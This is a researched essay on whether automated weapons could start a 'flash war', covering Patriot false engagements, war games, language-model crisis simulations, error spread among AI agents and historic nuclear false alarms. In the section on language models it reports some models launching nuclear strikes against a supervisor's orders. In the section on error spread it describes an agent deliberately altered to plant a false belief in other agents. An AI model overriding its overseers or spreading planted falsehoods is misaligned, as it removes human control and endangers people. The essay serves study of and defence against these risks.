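The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. He argued that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and pointed out that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter. A missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against weapons and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance.

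Lindsay's argument narrows the places where a flash war could start. He accepts that automation works where the problem is stable and well defined, and air defence comes closer to that than commanding an invasion does. But he mostly shows that automated systems would perform badly in war, and systems that perform badly could still start a flash war. The booksellers' rules, for example, were simple and worked terribly. If Parnas is right that nobody can test such software realistically before a war, that is also a reason to expect the first dangerous interaction to happen during one. AI has improved greatly since 2023, which weakens some of Lindsay's claims about the limits of the software. It weakens his point about data less, because even a very capable system has no record of past battles between swarms to learn from.

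States also face pressure to automate. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He acknowledged that it might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing to delegate. Ten years later, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the head of the Pentagon was calling for AI to be adopted at "wartime speed". ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, so it has a reason to emphasise the haste. The call also covers much software that does not fire weapons.

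### The Patriots that fired at nothing

How armed forces act under pressure is a better guide to whether they will let software fire than what officials say in peacetime. In January 1991, at the start of the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, computers automatically directed how the Patriot batteries in the Gulf responded to threats, and soldiers had no role in deciding whether to fire, according to the US Department of Defense. The batteries detected false targets 20 times and fired 22 or 24 missiles at them, depending on the report.

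The false signals came from the coalition's own equipment. Patriot's radar was open at the back, so it could pick up stray emissions from radar aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars and communications systems. Flaws in the software then caused the system to classify this noise as incoming missiles.

On 18 January, two days before Iraq's first real missile attack on the Dhahran area of Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery there fired at one of these false targets. Its shots were then taken as evidence of an attack, and the Army credited it with the first successful interception of a Scud, Iraq's main ballistic missile. One unit reported seeing a Scud fly south. Another account described three incoming missiles, one of which had supposedly hit an area where American troops were living. Troops put on full chemical protection, and a reconnaissance vehicle searched for chemical agents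 and found none. Pentagon researchers later found only one record from the time that correctly stated that no missile had come.

The false engagements took days to stop. Patriot units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire, and the Army changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars. The researchers found no false engagements after 23 January, five days after the first. They thought the repairs were probably the reason, so it is unclear how much the operators contributed.

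This episode supports the first premise, because an army short of time handed the decision to computers, but it also supports the sceptics, because the army took the decision back within a week. That delay was tolerable because the false targets did not return fire. If each false engagement had triggered an automatic response from Iraq, the army would have had to take back the decision within minutes.

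Manual control does not rule out an unintended launch either. In 2003, after a Patriot battery had shot down the British Tornado, crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. According to Scharre, when a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an operator switched a battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, unaware or forgetting that it was in a mode that would then fire by itself. The missile hit Lieutenant White's F/A-18. The Washington Post instead reported that the headquarters ordered the launch. If Scharre is right, the operator triggered the launch without deciding to fire.

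### Would each response provoke another?

A Patriot missile fired at a false target over Saudi Arabia does nothing to Iraq. Most of the automatic weapons that armed forces have trusted for decades are similar, in that they shoot down missiles, rockets and shells near what they defend, and the wreckage falls on their own side. Even repeated mistakes give an enemy's software nothing to respond to, so the second premise fails and the exchange ends with the first response.

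Escalation without a decision is more plausible when an automated response hits the other side. Altmann and Sauer mention defensive systems that automatically target the source of incoming fire. If both armies along a border had such systems, one shell, or one false report of a shell, could start an exchange. Ships and drones operating close to their opponents could also start one, because an interceptor aimed at a suspected missile may hit a patrol aircraft instead. Whether the automation is defensive or offensive therefore matters more to this argument than whether it is simple software or AI.

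Several ordinary practices could lead automated systems to answer an attack with more force than they received, although a cautious government would surely tell them to use less. Crews often fire more than one missile to be sure of a hit. The Vincennes fired two at one airliner, and the Patriot headquarters in Iraq ordered two for one jet. An enemy system that counts missiles would register a doubling. Commanders may also want to answer harder than they were hit to deter the next attack, and designers have a reason to make a swarm fire everything immediately if it might not survive to fire later.

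In the model, one side can also make escalation harder without the other's agreement. If A holds its multiplier to 0.5, B's multiplier would have to exceed 2 every time for the fighting to grow. A does have to accept that B will sometimes do better in an exchange.

### Missiles take minutes, decisions may take less

Stock trades take microseconds, but missiles and aircraft take much longer because they have to travel to their targets. Scharre also acknowledges this in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he says that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, a back-and-forth exchange might last several hours, and even a very fast invasion would take days. If each side waited for the other's missiles to land before responding, six exchanges, each with one 20-minute flight in each direction, would take four hours. That is uncomfortably fast for a government, but long enough for someone to make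 a phone call.

The delay protects people only if the systems wait for a missile to land before responding. Sensors can detect a launch well before impact, and in 1991 the American network could already warn the whole theatre within minutes of a launch. If both sides' software fired back within a minute of detecting a launch, all 12 salvos of the six exchanges would be in the air before the first missile landed and leaders could see any damage.

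Running out of ammunition would eventually stop the exchange, but too late to keep it small. Suppose that A and B have 100 missiles each, that A's radar shows a single missile which doesn't exist, and that each side fires 1.2 missiles for every incoming one it detects. A would run short in its tenth salvo, and by then the two sides would have fired more than 180 missiles between them.

A jammer's signal travels at the speed of light, so jamming can escalate without the delay of a weapon's flight. If two opposing jamming systems each raised their power when they detected interference from the other, both could reach full power in less than a second without injuring anyone. But radars, radios and satellite navigation would fail on both sides, and commanders who did not know about the exchange might wrongly take the failures as a signal that an attack had begun.

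Scharre expects machines to take over first in cyberspace. He says some Russian attacks have knocked out Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. But an attacker usually needs to have broken into a network beforehand, so a defender's software cannot always retaliate immediately. He expects physical warfare to take longer, with small swarms in perhaps 15 to 20 years and something beyond human control on a large scale in 30 or 40. He considers slow adoption by militaries the biggest obstacle, so rapid progress in AI would shorten his timetable less than one might think.

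### From a clash of machines to a war

Suppose the first four premises hold, and two swarms destroy each other over the sea in 40 seconds. The two governments now have a crisis, but it becomes a war only if they decide to keep fighting. Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned weapons make it politically easier to attack, because no soldiers are at risk. By the same reasoning, leaders should find it easier to forgive the loss of fifty drones than the loss of one crew. The mild response to the Russian drones over Poland, which killed nobody, is consistent with this.

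The fifth premise is therefore weaker than it first appears, at least where the machines fight only each other, but it is stronger where the automated exchange kills people or hits a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. Leaders would also have unusual trouble working out what the other side intended. Scharre worries that when a machine does something surprising, nobody will know whether its government meant it to. Each government might find from its logs that its own software had followed its rules and only responded to an attack. Both would take this as proof that the other had started it, and from there the danger is ordinary inadvertent escalation.

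A full flash war, in which machines take two states from peace to large-scale fighting on their own, would require automated weapons along much of a front and governments that have authorized them to strike the other's territory. A flash skirmish that leaves frightened leaders a few minutes to interpret it would require much less automation and authority to strike, and seems considerably more likely.

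### The nearest thing to a documented case

There is no publicly documented case of two opposing automated systems escalating against each other. The closest military incident in Scharre's CNAS report involved friendly forces. In March 2003, a day after the British Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar in Iraq locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, and nobody was killed. The incident resembled automated escalation in that one weapon system's output appeared as a threat on another's instruments. But a person fired the missile, it was the only shot, and both sides had every reason to stop once they identified each other.

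The lack of known flash wars is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because hardly any opponents have both let software strike the other side without human approval. The war in Ukraine has involved more drones than any before it, but Scharre said in late 2025 that people still controlled most of them remotely. An exchange in cyberspace might also look like an ordinary outage to everyone outside the two governments involved.

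## What war games and AI experiments show

Researchers have no real flash war to study, so they use games and simulations. In a war game, players make the decisions that officers or ministers would face in an invented crisis. A game can reveal options and reasons nobody had thought of, but it can't show how often real leaders would act the same way, because players' mistakes don't kill anyone.

### A game with machines on both sides

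*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020 and written by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons and AI. The game was a direct, if rough, test of the flash-war argument because it was designed to explore whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if the two sides made decisions that fast.

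The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo has retold the game move by move. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at both allied fleets, which withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

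RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account suggests that misjudged intentions mattered at least as much. The Americans did not understand the blockade, and the Chinese side may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The allies sank the submarine deliberately, after concluding that China's behaviour was unacceptable. The autonomous missile defences provoked nothing, as one would expect, because they only shoot down incoming threats.

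In RAND's war game, the allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and exposed machines to attack, which RAND considers the less escalatory arrangement. China mostly let machines decide and put people at risk, so its machines made surprising moves and its people died when the allies responded. But the allies' caution also let China decide when the fighting would intensify, and a government that expected its own caution to have this effect might well choose more automation.

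This was one exploratory game with imagined weapons, and other players might have ended it differently. It tested how people interpret an opponent's automated moves once they know what those moves were. It contained no false signal, since the ships and aircraft reported lost really had been lost.

### Lost drones and lost crews

Wong's team had wondered whether anyone would care if robots destroyed each other. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg more carefully tested the difference between losing machines and losing people, by running several versions of one game with a single fact changed.

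In one war game, 28 people with military experience were split into seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to the same incident. A missile from the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

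All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. An Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, escorts for later flights or a show of force, and some players made jokes. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost a crew.

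Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident, giving them five possible responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too preferred milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. The difference remained even when the pilot of the crewed plane had survived.

This supports the idea that a clash between machines need not become a war, but it also shows how much damage a wrong label could do. All seven teams knew whether the aircraft they had lost was crewed. If a display had wrongly labeled a drone as a crewed aircraft, the team would presumably have reasoned like those that called for strikes, and a correction an hour later might have come too late. In the earlier example of a jammed drone on a border, A's commanders retaliate because they believe that B has fired at a crewed patrol aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that this belief would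 matter a great deal.

His teams faced no live opponent, so nobody retaliated against their strikes, and they considered only one loss. He accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring harsher responses. In another game, he found that people are also more willing to shoot down an opponent's drones. Drones could therefore make incidents more common but each one less dangerous. In the RAND game, the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft eventually drew a lethal response.

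### Why cyberattacks provoke less retaliation

In related research on cyberattacks, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked whether the public cares how an attack was made if the damage is the same. Their article for Good Authority, a political science website, describes an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. The researchers varied the means (a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear weapon) and the severity of the damage.

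In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. The reason for the difference is unclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find it less frightening than bombs. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study from Stanford, notes that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses, which makes the second explanation less convincing.

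Members of the public filling in a form may decide differently from a cabinet, and 42 percent is still a large share. The restraint also depends on knowing that the attack came through a computer. If hackers cut the power to a radar station during a missile attack, its commanders may assume a missile did it and would then have no reason to respond more mildly.

Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, go further, arguing from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis, presumably because a government can use them to respond without firing. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against relying on this. Nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals, and the paper finds no basis in the research for confidence that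 they would calm one.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger game that comes closer to such a crisis. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly assigned teams to be told that they had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, that their own system was vulnerable, both, or neither. Theories about a "use it or lose it" dilemma predict that the vulnerable teams would be tempted to use nuclear weapons first.

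The teams with a way into the enemy's system were the more immediate danger, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The danger from the vulnerable teams was slower to develop. Some wanted to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to rely on automation, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them.

This is indirect but important evidence about false alarms. A government that automates its response may feel less pressure to strike first, but it has also removed the people who might later notice that a warning is false. However, the players knew in advance about the weakness in their system. The researchers did not design the game to test the harder decision a team would face if it saw what appeared to be an attack on a screen that might have been hacked.

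### Language models as heads of state

War games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players. Militaries are adopting such models too, so how the models behave in a crisis is interesting in itself.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Escalation rose at first with every model, sometimes suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and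 that violent or nuclear acts were rare. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. All five models are now obsolete, so the experiment matters mainly for its design, which others have reused.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used the simulation to test how easily a user could get the players to escalate less. They ran each version ten times with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. First they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Then they restored the original temperature and added short passages to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

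| Change to the simulation | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to think about goals and unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what researchers know about escalation barely helped, but asking it to write down its thoughts about avoiding escalation cut the escalation score by more than half. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, even in the calmest versions. The eight countries together carried out about six nuclear acts in ten games with the original prompt and none with the de-escalation prompt. Ten games are too few to show that the danger has gone, because a model that averaged one nuclear act every five games would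 produce none in about one in seven sets of ten games.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if a few dozen words can halve escalation, as their results suggest, a careless or aggressive prompt might increase it just as easily, and officers are unlikely to write calm prompts during a war. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always backs down would score very well even though it might be useless to a country under attack.

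Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The study found that better reasoning did not remove the risk and that some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found that the models differed widely. Elbaum and Panter report that models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom, so a country's name can change the result.

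In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one tactical nuclear strike occurred in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. The experiment is one of the few in which accidental escalation could occur, and in most games at least one action turned out more severe than the model had intended.

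The models reasoned about each other in some detail. In one match, Claude wrote that its larger arsenal gave it "escalation dominance", the ability to force the other side to retreat by credibly threatening to go one step further. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, it identified a spiral between itself and Gemini and de-escalated. GPT-5.2 tended to hold back in games without a deadline, which Payne argues encouraged its opponents to escalate and led it to lose.

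### What the rules of the simulation decide

Payne takes GPT-5.2's losses as support for Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains the advantage if it keeps control. But restraint easily looks like failure in a game with a winner. A real government may be better off giving up a disputed province and keeping its cities.

Rivera's scoring has a similar problem, because no experiment can show that its weights are right. A peace initiative counts as −2 points and a nuclear attack as 60, so 30 peace initiatives cancel out one nuclear attack. Some such weighting is reasonable, but a different ratio would change the averages.

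The share of games that include a nuclear action also depends on how many actions each game contains. In Elbaum and Panter's original version, about one action in 400 was nuclear. Each game contained about 256 actions, so if the nuclear ones had occurred independently, almost half of the games would have included at least one. The same results could therefore be reported as "one action in 400" or "nearly half of all games", and the second sounds far more alarming. Payne's 95 percent is also a share of games, which averaged about 16 turns each.

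Language models also differ from the people they are supposed to represent. Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues (2024) compared them with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the game, players must decide what to do after an American automated weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, which is close to the point where a technical error becomes a political crisis. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed in many individual choices. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions, although such people would probably behave very differently.

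More recent work covers a wider range of situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, human players represented NATO against an opponent played by AI. A Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and NATO had to judge whether it was a civilian project or a military move. The organisers deliberately gave both sides incomplete information, which is more realistic than a full briefing but differs from giving them a false report that looks true.

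The simulations test whether a leader, or an AI adviser, would treat a local event as a strategic threat. They provide almost no evidence about how automated weapons would react to each other. A Patriot battery applies narrow rules to radar data and may have only seconds to fire, whereas a language model playing a president reads a written account of the day's events and chooses a policy from a list. A system could be reckless about nuclear threats but never mistake a jet for a missile, or the reverse.

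### How errors pass between AI agents

Researchers can more easily test whether a mistake grows or dies out as it spreads by using AI agents, language models that carry out tasks and send each other messages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment of this kind. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, for example for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. It got about 96 percent right at the start and under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

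If the loss was steady, each rewrite lost about 6 percent of the answers that were still correct. Someone comparing two consecutive versions could miss a loss that small. The rate itself means little, because the experiment used an old model and asked it to change the style, which a military staff would not do. But the experiment does show that a report can become unreliable on its way up a chain of command without anyone lying.

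In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), Tianjie Ju and colleagues deliberately altered one AI agent to hold a false belief and argue for it persuasively. Other agents began repeating the falsehood. Some also stored the conversation and later retrieved it as background information, so the error could outlast the agent that introduced it. An outdated target record can persist in a military database in the same way.

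*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of organising a group of AI agents in which one makes mistakes, on tasks including coding, mathematics and translation. Performance fell by 5.5 percent when one agent supervised others who could also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two arrangements, a chain and a group of equals. Letting agents challenge each other's work helped, as did adding an inspector to review every message. These defences corrected up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

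The number of links also mattered. Xu Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that groups with a moderate number of links usually did best. With too few links, useful information did not reach the agents that needed it, and with too many, errors reached everyone. This fits the earlier calculation, in which extra links mostly spread a mistake when the linked units have no evidence of their own. The agents in these experiments likewise had no sensors, only the task and each other's messages.

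*From Spark to Fire* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the situation closest to a false signal spreading through a military network. The researchers planted a single false statement in groups of AI agents built with six widely used software frameworks, and the whole group could come to accept it. Once the agents agreed, they were harder to correct. The researchers also added software that tracks which messages each claim came from, much like the labels that prevent double counting on a data link. This raised the share of cases in which the group resisted the error from 32 percent to over 89 percent.

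These encouraging results support keeping a record of where reports come from, but they probably overstate how well the same defences would work in a war. An inspector can redo a sum or rerun a piece of code, but it cannot re-examine a radar echo that has vanished. If the first report is false and every later message repeats it accurately, the inspector will find no mistake in how the report was passed on. The agents were also not under attack, so they risked little by taking time to check.

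### A network model of escalation

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons work for the US Department of Energy, have tried to model escalation across domains. *Exploring Multilayer Network Models to Build a Scientific Basis for Integrated Deterrence* (Wallace, Boggs and colleagues, 2025) represents 12 countries as nodes in a network with three layers, for diplomatic, military and economic power. The links in each layer compare the countries, for instance by military strength or economic size.

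Formulas connect one kind of military strength to another. For example:

air strike capacity = 0.75 × fighters × (0.75 × supporting aircraft + 0.5 × area denial)

Area denial is the ability to keep an enemy out of a region. If a country loses a satellite that supports area denial, its air strike capacity also falls, even though it hasn't lost an aircraft. In one run, such a loss lowered the air strike capacity of a country called Blue from 0.16 to 0.14 on the model's scale.

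The team developed three crises but analysed only one with the model. A country called Red destroys a Blue surveillance satellite. Blue can destroy a Red satellite in return, or it can also send aircraft to regain the view it has lost. Red then responds either in kind or more forcefully, which gives four possible paths. In the main runs, each attack halved whatever capability it hit.

Both countries kept most of their strength when they answered only in kind. On that path, Blue's score for command, intelligence and other supporting capabilities fell by 22 percent, compared with 55 percent on the path where both sides were most aggressive. Wallace and colleagues take this as a weak sign that tit-for-tat is the best strategy. The evidence is very weak because the researchers wrote each path's moves in advance, and paths with more attacks naturally destroy more. The ranking stayed the same when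 they changed the weights in the formulas and reduced some of the losses, but those checks used the same scripted paths. They acknowledge that the 50 percent figure was arbitrary and that the model cannot explain human decisions.

The scenario is more useful for showing how the two sides could misunderstand each other even without a false report. Blue may see its aircraft as a way to restore what it had before the attack. But to fly them safely, Blue has to attack Red's air defences, which Red could easily see as a major escalation.

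A false report could lead a country to escalate before its own threshold has been reached. Wallace and colleagues mention that a country might set such a threshold in advance, such as a nuclear response if it loses 75 percent of its area-denial capability. In their model, one attack removes half of this capability and a second removes half of the rest, which brings the loss to 75 percent. If Blue's headquarters mistook two reports of one attack for two attacks, it would conclude that Red had crossed the threshold when half of Blue's capability was still intact. The published model cannot show this because it tracks what countries have lost, not what they believe they have lost.

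### The experiment that would test the whole chain

None of the studies described here plants a false track in one side's network and follows it through linked forces on both sides. The experiments with AI agents follow an error but have no opponent, while players in the war games face an opponent, or at least an incident, but mostly receive true reports.

Such an experiment would need two teams, each with several posts that have their own sensors and displays. One radar post on team A would show a missile that doesn't exist. The researchers would record which posts' crews accept the track, which ones question it, how long any correction takes and whether A fires at something belonging to B. B's players would see only what A did and would have to decide whether it was a mistake, as Pakistan's leaders had to when an Indian missile landed near Mian Channu.

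The researchers could then change one feature at a time. Half of the games might show where each report came from, or allow weapons to fire unless an officer objects. The players could also state how certain they are at each stage. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey experiment in which 2,025 people weighed retaliation against suspects whose guilt was, for example, 70 or 40 percent certain. Similar percentages from the players would show whether repeated reports make a crew more confident than the evidence justifies. Some games should include a real missile, because a network that rejects every false track may do so only because it ignores real attacks too.

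The main difficulty is that the outcome people fear is probably rare. If a false track leads to a serious exchange in one game out of 100, researchers would need about 300 games for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Schneider and colleagues had 115 teams, an exceptional number for this kind of research. If those teams were paired against each other, they could play 57 games, and at that rate they would more likely than not see no serious exchange.

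AI agents could play thousands of games, enough to find rare failures and compare remedies. People would still have to play some games to check whether the agents make the kinds of mistakes people make. Lamparth's comparison gives some reason to doubt that the agents would.

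## What has stopped false alarms from becoming wars

False alarms in nuclear warning systems provide some evidence of how a false signal could escalate a conflict, which nobody has tested deliberately. Several times since the 1950s, officers have received reports of an enemy attack that was not happening and had minutes to decide whether to believe them. None of these alarms led to a nuclear war. Congress investigated the American cases, so the records of them are fairly good. Outsiders know about the Soviet and Russian cases largely from participants who talked years later.

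### A training tape and a 46-cent chip

On the morning of 9 November 1979, a huge Soviet launch appeared on screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. It also appeared at the Pentagon, its alternate command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The attack looked realistic because the data came from a training simulation that had got into the live warning system. NORAD apparently never managed to reproduce how it got there.

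Over the next six minutes, ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Officers also contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and concluded that the alarm was false because none had detected a launch. The agreement between four command posts had not independently confirmed an attack, since all four got their data from NORAD's computers. The simulation had entered at those computers and had not affected the sensors, so officers could still use them to check the warning.

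The next failure came at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off from Hawaii. But the number of missiles shown kept changing and differed between headquarters, and NORAD's own screens showed no attack. The sensor stations had again detected no missiles. The failure recurred three days later.

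Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to show that its links were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had started turning some of the zeros into 2s. The system did not check the messages for such errors. NORAD later changed the test messages so that a fault could not make one look like an attack, and the Air Force built a separate site for testing software.

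Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, writes in his memoir that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when a third call cancelled the alarm. The story is usually dated to 1979, but the hour and the 2s in the missile counts better fit June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused a false alarm.

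Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who looked into these failures, counted 147 reports in 18 months, or about one every four days, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack had begun. Most went no further than a conference call. Frequent practice probably made the staff good at recognising false alarms, but it could also make them careless. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in 1979 that officials handled such alerts with disturbing complacency.

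### Five missiles in 1983, one rocket in 1995

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. US-Soviet relations were very poor after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

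Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that the United States had more than a thousand land-based missiles and was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five. He had also helped write the system's manual and knew that it had entered service with faults, and the operators watching the satellites' visual images saw no missiles. Soviet ground radars might have settled the question, but they could not have detected a missile for about a quarter of an hour, and Petrov decided in about five minutes. He put his confidence at fifty-fifty. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

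Petrov could not launch anything, and it is unclear how far the warning travelled beyond him. His superiors could still have checked the radars. The claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore hard to support, though he did stop the error before frightened and elderly leaders had to judge it. He also asked whether the attack made sense, which software might not have done.

In 1995 a false alarm reached a head of state. On 25 January Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar picked up a fast, climbing object that resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Even a single missile could look like the start of an attack, because Russian planners had long worried that an enemy would first explode one warhead at high altitude to blind their radars.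 President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his commanders, for the first time.

The radar detected a real rocket, but the crew misidentified it. After about eight minutes, the rocket's path showed it was heading away from Russia. Norway had sent a launch notice to Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but someone in Moscow had failed to pass it to the radar crews. Some analysts suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode for effect. Even in the most alarming account, Russia was at peace with the United States and had no particular reason to expect an attack.

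### When a false alarm arrives in a crisis

On the night of 5 November 1956, Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union had just threatened them with rockets. Four reports reached Washington within hours: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet MiG fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down there, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's plans for nuclear war.

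The political scientist Paul Bracken retells this in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). The jets over Turkey were a flock of swans. The fighters over Syria were a much smaller group than reported, escorting the Syrian president home from Moscow, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. In Bracken's account, the Canberra came down because of mechanical trouble. Histories of the air campaign record a Canberra lost to a Syrian fighter at about that time, so the original report may have been close to the truth, but the loss was not a sign of a Soviet attack.

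The four reports came from separate sources, so no system of labels would have caught the error. All four were read by someone who expected Soviet action. On a quiet night, a radar operator who picked up swans would probably have waited to see what they did.

Bracken thought a failed chip was very unlikely to cause a war in peacetime, because officers who saw an attack on the screen would also see that the enemy's bombers were parked and its submarines were in port. In a crisis, however, one side may go on alert, which the other side's sensors are built to detect. If American commanders act on a false report and disperse their bombers, Soviet satellites and listening posts detect the move, and Soviet commanders disperse their missiles. The Americans see that and take a further step. Each side has its own chain of command and safeguards, but the two warning systems now behave like a single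 system that nobody designed or controls. Only the first report has to be false, because each side is then reacting to what the other has really done. Bracken compared this process with the mobilisations of 1914.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes a false alarm that occurred while forces were on alert during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order to take off. Pilots of nuclear-armed fighters were heading for the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

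Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. Its operators were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned the report was false when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

Sagan draws two lessons from cases like these. Safety devices can create new dangers, as the alarm at Volk Field did. Organisations also learn less from near misses than they should, partly because people have reasons to hide them or describe them as successes. A simulated attack got into the live warning system in 1962 and again in 1979. Both times somebody worked out the truth within minutes. Sagan thinks luck and good practice both contributed, but that nobody can rely on the luck.

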